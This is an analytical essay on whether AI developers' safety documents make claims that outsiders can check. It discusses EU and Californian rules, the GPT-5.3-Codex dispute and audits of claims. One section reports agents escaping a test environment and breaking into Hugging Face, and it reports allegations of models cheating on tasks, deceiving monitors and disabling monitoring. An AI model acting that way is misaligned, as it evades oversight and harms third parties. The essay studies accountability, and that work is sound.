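# Does Requiring More Detail Make AI Safety Documents Checkable?

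## What are AI safety documents, and what does it take to check one?

Companies that develop AI models write AI safety documents to describe what a model can do, what harm it could cause, and why they think it is safe enough to release. The four kinds in use are model cards, system cards, risk reports and safety cases. Companies write them mostly about their own products and base them largely on tests they ran themselves. Researchers and governments have pressed for more detail because they think it makes companies easier to hold to what they write. Detail does this only if it lets someone outside the company find out when a claim is false, and much of the detail in these documents doesn't make that possible.

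### Four kinds of document

The first of these documents was the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. It would name the model's maker and version, list the uses it was and was not built for, and break down test results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. The paper's sample cards describe a program that detects smiles and another that detects abusive comments. The intended users were engineers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by the model's decisions. A model card is closer to the datasheet for an electronic component than to an argument that a product is safe.

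Developers still write cards in this original sense. In November 2026 OpenAI published one for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised the card for reporting the program's error rates. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

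A system card covers both the model and the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the ground that risk arises where data, model and product meet. Meta's cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for a much more substantial document, usually published at launch, which customers, researchers and officials read for evidence about safety. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did" on safety risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, the company's internal use of the models, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why it is useful to cover the whole system. The two products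 are one model with two sets of safeguards, so a description of the model alone could not distinguish them.

The names for these documents aren't standardized. Google has long published "model cards", and Microsoft has long published "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose. Many models are released with no such document. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found a published safety result for 31 of them. Nine of those 31 had a result published at or before launch.

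A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the dangers from its models and of why it judges them acceptable. Because it isn't tied to one launch, evaluators and officials can use it to follow the developer's overall judgement over time. Cards refer to it for part of their reasoning, so a reader who wants the whole argument needs both documents. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic "alignment" risk (roughly, the risk from a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists the matching part of the next Claude card as an "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning a change to an existing assessment.

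A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from engineering and is older than AI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in industries like nuclear power and aviation. The company responsible for the system presents its case, independent reviewers challenge it, and a regulator may withhold a certificate until it is satisfied with the argument. The safety case is therefore written before the system goes into use, often mainly for an official who can refuse to approve it.

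### Length, detail and specificity

A long document may not be a thorough one. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues counted the pages of OpenAI's cards, and four of their counts show that a card's length has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

| Model | Year of card | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 |
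| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 31 |

A reader can't infer a model's risk from the page count of its safety document. GPT-5.1's document is about a twelfth as long as GPT-4's because it is an addendum, a type that OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists alongside full system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the safeguards are largely those of GPT-5 and refers the reader to the earlier card. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. The addendum covers that grade in one sentence, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes four biology tests. Some of the system card's extra length does reflect risk, since GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

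Length doesn't make documents easier to use either. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 cards, which together with their supporting pages contained about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They still found the models hard to compare, because developers run different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on nearly every major card, skips much of the text. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that many passages have to be there in case something goes wrong, but "look exactly the way you would expect".

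A document's level of detail is how much information it gives about a matter. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes how Meta disclosed less about the training data for LLaMA 2 than for the original LLaMA. The original model's card gave the share of data from each source, including 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The LLaMA 2 card mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data, which left out information useful to anyone studying the model. Still, readers could not have judged from the earlier percentages whether the model was safe, and nobody outside Meta could have confirmed them without the training data.

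The more possible observations a statement rules out, the more specific it is. The five pages on GPT-5.1 contain both very specific and very vague statements. One table scores models on difficult conversations involving harassment, where a higher number means fewer unsafe replies. GPT-5.1 Thinking got 0.747, worse than its predecessor's 0.815. Those figures rule out almost every other result. A page or so later, OpenAI writes that the new models "do not have a plausible chance" of reaching its High threshold in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It bases this on evaluations it does not name, so it is hard to think of a test result that the claim would rule out.

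### Four conditions for checking a claim

A claim, in what follows, is a statement in one of these documents about what a model can do, cannot do, or has safeguards against doing. The demand that such claims be testable is not new. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, asked developers to make "verifiable claims", by which they meant falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. They complained that claims about AI were often too vague to assess with the limited information in public. That complaint joins two faults, vague wording and missing information, and a company can cure either one and leave the other. It helps to split the demand further. A claim is checkable by a given outsider, in the sense that this person could test it and show it to be false if it is false, when four conditions hold:

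1. Refutable content: the claim excludes some observation.
2. A stated protocol: the document gives the full recipe of the test, meaning the items, model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring.
3. Access: the outsider can obtain what is needed to make the observation.
4. A stated link: the document explains how the result bears on the conclusion about safety.

A sentence can easily sound firm while claiming little that could be refuted. Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). If a user found such a jailbreak a week later, that would refute a claim that none exists, but not Anthropic's statement, which only describes the result of its own search.

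The protocol matters because small choices move scores a long way. In one of the biology tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave a deliberately safe partial answer 30% of the time. OpenAI counts such replies as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so that refusals don't hide ability. An outsider who counted them as failures would get a much lower number from the same model and the same questions, and neither side would have made a mistake. (Not every claim needs a protocol this badly. A flat statement that a model never does something falls to one well-documented counterexample, however the finder came upon it.)

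A checker needs access to the test items, the right version of the model and the means to run it. Brundage and colleagues were already worried that academics lack the computing power to examine large systems. Safeguards have since become another obstacle. Anthropic ran its risk tests on Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its extra safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so an ordinary customer cannot repeat the tests that matter most. Developers can also have a good reason to keep test questions secret. OpenAI and a partner firm, Gryphon Scientific, never published one of their biology question sets, so OpenAI can call it "uncontaminated", meaning that no model has been trained on the answers.

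The cybersecurity part of the same card is a good model of a stated link. OpenAI names three tests and writes that excelling on all of them is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability. A critic could refute that conclusion by showing that the model fails one of the three tests. In the GPT-5 card, by contrast, OpenAI names a benchmark for social bias and gives the raw scores without defining fairness, as Khuu and colleagues point out. A bad score on that benchmark would be worrying, but it would not contradict any conclusion.

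### Who is checking?

Whether a document is checkable depends on who is checking it, because outsiders differ in what they can access. An outsider here is anyone the developer does not employ, and the term covers people in three quite different positions.

Members of the public, along with journalists, most academics, customers and rival companies, have the published text and whatever product the company sells. A commissioned reviewer gets more, on terms agreed with the developer. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic reported that the findings were consistent with its own view of the model's ability to speed up AI research. A regulator may be able to demand material that the developer would rather keep private, depending on the law. In 2024, NTIA assumed a similar division, with some information available to everyone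 and sensitive information available only to trusted groups, including government.

The child-safety card shows how much these positions can differ. Its figure of 61.3% is already specific, but OpenAI measured it on access-controlled images from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries. A body with lawful access to them could test the figure, but the public could not, even if the card were better worded.

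### One claim in four versions

In this invented example, a developer wants to state that its new model, M, is safe to release with respect to biological weapons.

The first version is "Model M poses low biological risk." It meets none of the conditions. Even if somebody used M to help prepare an attack, the developer could answer that the risk had been low, not zero.

The second version is "Model M is worse than expert biologists at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures." The claim would now be false if M did better than the experts. But it doesn't specify which procedures, which experts, or how many tries, so if a critic ran a test and got the opposite result, the developer could reply that it was the wrong test.

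The third version reads: "Version 2.1 of Model M, with refusals switched off, no web access and one attempt per question, answered 31% of the 150 questions in Test T correctly. The median score of twelve expert biologists was 40%. The prompts and marking rules are in the appendix." This version adds the protocol and most of the detail. A reader might well think it is complete, even though nobody outside the company has the questions or the unrestricted model, and the text leaves out what a score of 45% would have meant.

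Version four keeps all of that and adds two sentences: "The national regulator and an independent reviewer hold the questions and can run version 2.1. If either finds that M scores above 40%, our judgement of low risk is wrong, and we will withdraw the model until we have added safeguards." The second sentence is a falsification condition, in which the developer states what result would prove it wrong. This links the test result to the judgement of low risk. The first sentence gives only the regulator and the reviewer access to the test, so version four is no more checkable than version three for everyone else.

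Real cards tend to fall between the last two versions. For example, OpenAI says one of its biology tests covers 52 laboratory procedures, with three questions on each. It also reports a trial of the test on 12 experts with doctorates and gives a threshold of 36.4%, the score of the expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI calls the threshold "indicative" and doesn't say in its description of the test what happens if a model crosses it.

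Version four also has limits. With 150 questions, a score of 31% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a reviewer who wrote new questions of the same kind and measured 36% would not have refuted it. A score under 40% also does not establish that the risk is low, because M might help an attacker in some way that Test T does not measure. A developer can meet three of the conditions by writing better sentences, but to meet the access condition it has to hand something over. This difference matters for any rule about what documents must contain, because version four's sentence about the regulator is useless if the regulator never receives the questions.

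## How much detail do the rules require?

The largest AI developers now write parts of their safety documents because regulators expect them to. In the European Union, developers who sign a code of practice promise a lot of detail, including the conditions under which their safety argument would fail, but they give most of it to a regulator in confidence. California requires much less detail, but it makes developers publish most of what they write and can penalise them for false statements.

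### What the EU's regulator receives

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as risk from the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned those duties into specific commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show compliance with the Act in another way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

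A company that signs must write two main documents. Its Framework sets out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. A Model Report applies that method to one model before the company puts the model on the market. The Model Report is roughly a system card that is addressed to an official and includes a safety case.

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers of model capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This helps with refutable content, the first of the four conditions for checking a claim. If the company says its model is below a tier, a test showing that the model has reached that tier would contradict the claim. The company could not make such a claim if the model had already passed every tier.

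However, the company decides where to set the boundaries between tiers. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests fail to bring out the most the model can do (weak elicitation), but the margin only has to be "appropriate". Measure 3.4 lets the company express its risk estimate either in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in a single word, such as "moderate". So the company can still give an estimate about as hard to refute as "Model M poses low biological risk", as long as it also defines measurable tiers.

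For each risk with tiers, the Framework must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. Anyone who could read the forecast could check it without access to the model, by waiting to see whether it came true. A company may give a probability distribution instead of a date, which makes a single miss much weaker evidence against the forecast.

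Measure 7.2 comes closest to requiring a falsification condition. The company must give a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report within a reasonable time.

This falls short of a true falsification condition. Suppose the maker of Model M writes that its justification would fail if further training made the model more capable, or if customers connected it to laboratory robots. Both are sensible things to watch for, but they are changes after release. They wouldn't tell a reviewer what test result would show that the company had misjudged M in the first place, as the developer in the invented example did by naming a score of 40%. Measure 7.6 also lists developments suggesting that the assessment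 was "materially inaccurate" as grounds for an update, but the company doesn't have to state in advance what those would be. The conditions in Measure 7.2 also don't have to be measurable, although the tiers do. The AI Office, the Commission body that receives the reports, could still press for numbers, because signatories accept that officials should read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk.

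The Code's requirements for evidence, in Measure 7.3, are demanding. The company must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks. For each test, it must describe most of what a protocol would contain: the tasks, how it ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any available scores from human experts. It must also compare the risks when its safeguards are in place with the risks from the fully elicited model, and describe the safeguards' limits.

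The company must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. From these transcripts, a reader can tell whether a model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or answered correctly but was marked wrong because of formatting, which the score alone doesn't show. Random selection stops the company from picking the transcripts that suit it. But if a scoring fault affected one transcript in ten, five random samples would include no affected transcripts about 59% of the time. With 50 samples, that falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, so it could look for such a fault if it had reason to suspect one.

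Measure 7.7 normally requires a company to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report immediately. The interim report must contain the safety justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail, but it need not include the test evidence. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results that support the justification.

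### What everyone else receives

The public gets far less detail. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes a summarised version of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The published Model Report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model, the company doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary.

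So a company can give the failure conditions and the random samples, the two most useful items for a critic, to the AI Office without publishing them. It may choose to publish them, as developers already do with many test scores in their system cards. But a reader who finds no failure conditions in the public version can't conclude that the full version lacks them too.

The Code does more for outside researchers in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring models after release. Companies must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators some of the access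 that ordinary customers lack, because an evaluator could test a model without its usual refusals.

This also has limits, because the company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators. Access to a model doesn't include access to the company's private test questions, so an evaluator couldn't repeat the tests that use them. The same exemption for similarly safe models applies here.

### Less detail for lower risks and smaller firms

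Under the Code's proportionality principle, the level of detail in documentation should match the systemic risks at each point in a model's life. A company therefore doesn't have to repeat a full assessment each time it makes a trivial change. The principle is also a little circular, because the level of detail depends on the company's first estimate of the risk, and officials use the resulting documents to judge how large that risk is.

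Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, may reduce the detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make necessary. The drafters also envisaged exempting them from some reporting commitments. This relief depends on the firm's size, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A shorter report needn't be less checkable, because a small firm could cut detail about how it built the model and keep every failure condition. But the clause doesn't require firms to cut the detail about building the model first.

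Whether anyone checks the details the EU requires depends heavily on the Commission. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. These powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. Before that date, the AI Office could read a company's account of a test, but the Commission could not use these powers to get the model and rerun the test.

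### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has applied since January 2026. A California Assembly analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The law covers "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines the "catastrophic risk" it deals with as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

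Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A reader could check most of these details quickly, but they are little help in judging how dangerous the model is. A large developer must also include "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

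The law doesn't define "summaries". A developer doesn't have to name its tests, report scores, describe how it ran the tests or state a threshold. It could arguably comply by writing a few sentences saying that it assessed biological and cyber risk, found neither to be catastrophic, consulted one outside firm and followed its framework. The California Legislature encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, but doesn't require it.

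This is odd, since the California Legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its opening findings. The law also requires state officials to periodically review which companies and models it should cover, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. But it includes no similar instruction for the safety claims themselves.

The safety framework is a more powerful tool. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies and the risks from its own use of its models. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 thus makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding but lets the company decide how exact they are.

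Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader should therefore at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator could later ask for the unredacted information.

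The public doesn't see everything that developers prepare under the law. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests.

### When is a false statement unlawful?

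SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception seems fair to a company that ran a serious test, reported it honestly and later turned out to be wrong. It also means that proving a claim false isn't enough to win a case. Someone must also look at what the company knew and how carefully it worked, and the internal record of the test may be more useful for that than the published summary. Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks already have access that outsiders lack, and the California Legislature helped by protecting them when they report violations to the Attorney General.

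Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company liable, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own framework. The good-faith exception covers only the statements, so a company that broke its framework by honest mistake could still be liable.

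OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company now wanted the law to go further, and quoted an expert who said this might also hinder its competitors.

The table sets out what each EU and Californian document must contain.

| Rule and document | What the developer must state | Who receives it | Level of detail | Falsification condition required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
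| EU Code, full Model Report | Why the risks are acceptable, with test evidence | AI Office | All relevant results and methods, and at least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Partly: foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |
| EU Code, published summary | Assessment results and safeguards | The public, where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | High-level descriptions | No |
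| SB 53, safety framework | How the developer approaches ten matters, including danger thresholds | The public | The developer decides | No |
| SB 53, transparency report | Basic facts about the model; large developers add risk assessments and results | The public | Summaries | No |
| SB 53, internal-use assessment | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | A summary | No |

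### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and the disagreement is over one phrase.

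A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one column for dangerous capabilities, one for the risks they create and one for the safeguards OpenAI will apply. For "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't specify how autonomous the model must be. In the risk column, however, OpenAI describes the danger of a model getting around the company's own monitoring as arising "[i]n conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

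The Midas Project thought GPT-5.3-Codex's High grade in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the safeguards. In the model's system card, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because OpenAI put other qualifications in the safeguards column, such as a requirement that applies only to "external deployment", and could have put one about autonomy there too. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because the description of the danger that the misalignment safeguards most obviously address begins with the disputed phrase. Another table adds to the ambiguity. It lists long-range autonomy as a research topic and gives as a "potential response"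 a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. This could apply only to models that have long-range autonomy, or to every High model. If it applies to every High model, OpenAI would have had to produce such a report for earlier models that it graded High only in biology.

If OpenAI is right about the phrase, an outsider would need to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and they can't tell from the card. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had the autonomy needed for such a scenario, but also that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and had relied on substitute tests. According to Nolan, the company added that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since a less advanced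 predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it continue to find new results after tens of hours of work. But when the security firm Irregular tested the model on planning and carrying out attacks with many stages, it solved none of the challenges. A reader can weigh these findings without reaching an answer, because OpenAI never stated how much autonomy would count.

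OpenAI also wrote in the card that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. So if the framework did require such safeguards, the monitoring OpenAI described would not have met the standard, by the company's own account.

Detail did some good here. The Midas Project could cite a specific promise because of the table, and outsiders knew about the monitoring only because of the card. But OpenAI could have prevented most of the argument with one more sentence in 2025, saying that the safeguards apply only to models that score above a given level on a named test of autonomy. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions, but the Midas Project thought it should have done so before releasing the model. Only the Attorney General can take such a case to court under SB 53,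 and the Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Fortune asked in February.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calvin and the head of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

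The definition of Critical is detailed. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out "novel" kinds of attack on "hardened" targets when given only a general goal. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. One break-in does not establish the ability to attack "many" systems. It might meet the second criterion, but OpenAI didn't define "hardened" or "novel" precisely enough to tell.

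California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging among other things that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it was developing models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive monitors. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general. Under that law, Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus restitution and the surrender of profits.

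Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An OpenAI spokesperson said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack.

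According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The lower number would be misleading if OpenAI presented it as complete and counted the same kind of incident both times. A court may have to decide whether it did. Someone could have read everything OpenAI published about the 27 incidents without learning that there were others.

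## How many published safety claims can be checked, and what wording prevents it?

The public can probably check only a minority of the safety claims that AI developers publish. The best available estimate is about one in five, from a small audit that covered both safety and performance claims. We can't estimate how common checkable claims are from lawsuits like California's, because a prosecutor picks the statements that look weakest. Researchers have instead scored the claims in ordinary documents one by one. Vague wording was a common fault, but outsiders also can't check some of the most precise claims, because the developer keeps the test private.

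### Two audits of individual claims

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, the first of two audits from 2026, assessed whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric and judged 13 of them (21%) directly verifiable.

The main faults were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test, and no access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. These correspond to three of the four conditions for checking a claim: refutable content, a stated protocol and access. The fourth condition is a link between the test result and the conclusion about safety. A missing link wasn't among the main faults, but developers may still explain the link poorly. People using a reproducibility rubric could easily overlook this problem, because they can establish that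 a score is reproducible without asking what it means for safety.

The figure of 21% is rough because it comes from only 61 claims. The standard error is √(0.213 × 0.787 / 61), or about 5.2 percentage points. The simplest calculation, roughly two standard errors either way, gives a range of 11% to 32%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 13% to 33%.

Both calculations assume that the claims are independent. They probably aren't, because the same team wrote all the claims in each document and is likely to have repeated its good and bad habits. If the correlation between claims in the same document were 0.2, the 61 claims would carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 11% to 36%.

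The choice of claims affects the result even more. Chaudhury took fewer than four claims per document on average, whereas Khuu and colleagues found 74 in GPT-5's system card alone. An auditor who picked numerical claims would get a much higher figure than one who picked claims from the executive summary. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, which seems right.

In a larger second audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule scored 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. On a three-point scale, Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims "well-supported", 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. For the safety claims alone, Mahule rated 26.3% well-supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

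Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure. A simple calculation that treats the 412 claims as independent gives almost exactly the same range, so Mahule's range probably doesn't account for similarities between claims in the same card. The true uncertainty is likely to be somewhat larger.

Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could test a claim, and Mahule asked how well the evidence supported it, so it would be a mistake to average the two results or to conclude that 2026's documents are between 21% and 38% checkable. A claim can meet either standard without meeting the other. If the maker of Model M published a full table of results from a private test, the claim might count as well supported, though nobody outside the company could repeat the test. If the maker instead wrote, with no evidence, that M never explains how to make nerve agents, the claim would be unsupported,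 but any customer could refute it by getting M to do so once.

The documents also differ in ways that would tend to make Mahule's sample look better than a sample of system cards from the largest developers. Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download, so outsiders already have some of the access they lack for a product like Mythos 5.1. HELM reports come from outside evaluators, who have less reason than a model's maker to describe it favorably.

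### Why a high transparency score doesn't mean checkable claims

A much better-known measure scores companies instead of claims. In its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with topics ranging from training data to whistleblower policies. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

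A company earns credit on most of the indicators by disclosing something. On a few, it earns credit only if outsiders could rerun a test, which the team took to require both the code and the prompts. The gap between the two kinds of indicator is large.

| What the company tested | Companies that published results at release (of 13) | Companies that published code and prompts for rerunning the tests |
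|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Its risks | 4 | 1 |
| The effect of its safeguards | 3 | 0 |

Across the three rows, companies published results in 19 cases and made them reproducible in 3, or 16%. This is close to Chaudhury's 21%, but I wouldn't make much of that, since one is a share of claims and the other a share of whole sets of tests. IBM accounts for two of the three reproducible cases and AI21 Labs for the other. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published reproducible results for any of the three kinds of test.

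No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. If a model saw the answers during training, an outsider could rerun the test, get the same high score and still overestimate what the model can do.

How the team scored "release stages" shows why disclosure is a poor guide to checkability. Seven companies got credit for describing the steps by which they release a model. Wan and colleagues give the example of Google, whose text begins "As appropriate" and says deployment "may start with testing internally" before the model goes to trusted testers and then to a small share of users. The sentence would still be true if Google skipped every step. Google later makes a firmer claim, that it requires additional testing before releasing a product to people under 18. An employee could contradict that, though an ordinary reader could not.

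The Index exists to measure transparency, so this isn't really a criticism of it. The team has also made it harder to earn points with empty statements. Earlier editions gave credit for describing a language model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", while the new one requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for.

These changes also make the trend hard to interpret. The average score fell by 17 points from 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, so the decline in the average score is probably partly real.

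*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a similar but cheaper exercise, which cost less than $3 in total. Software searched the web for documentation on 50 models. Three language models then labelled each topic "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority label counted. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the total score.

xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the highest of any company. It got 14 out of 100 in the Index. The two teams used different criteria and may have looked at different xAI models, so neither score need be a mistake. But a reader who wanted to know whether xAI's safety claims would stand up to testing would learn very little from either number.

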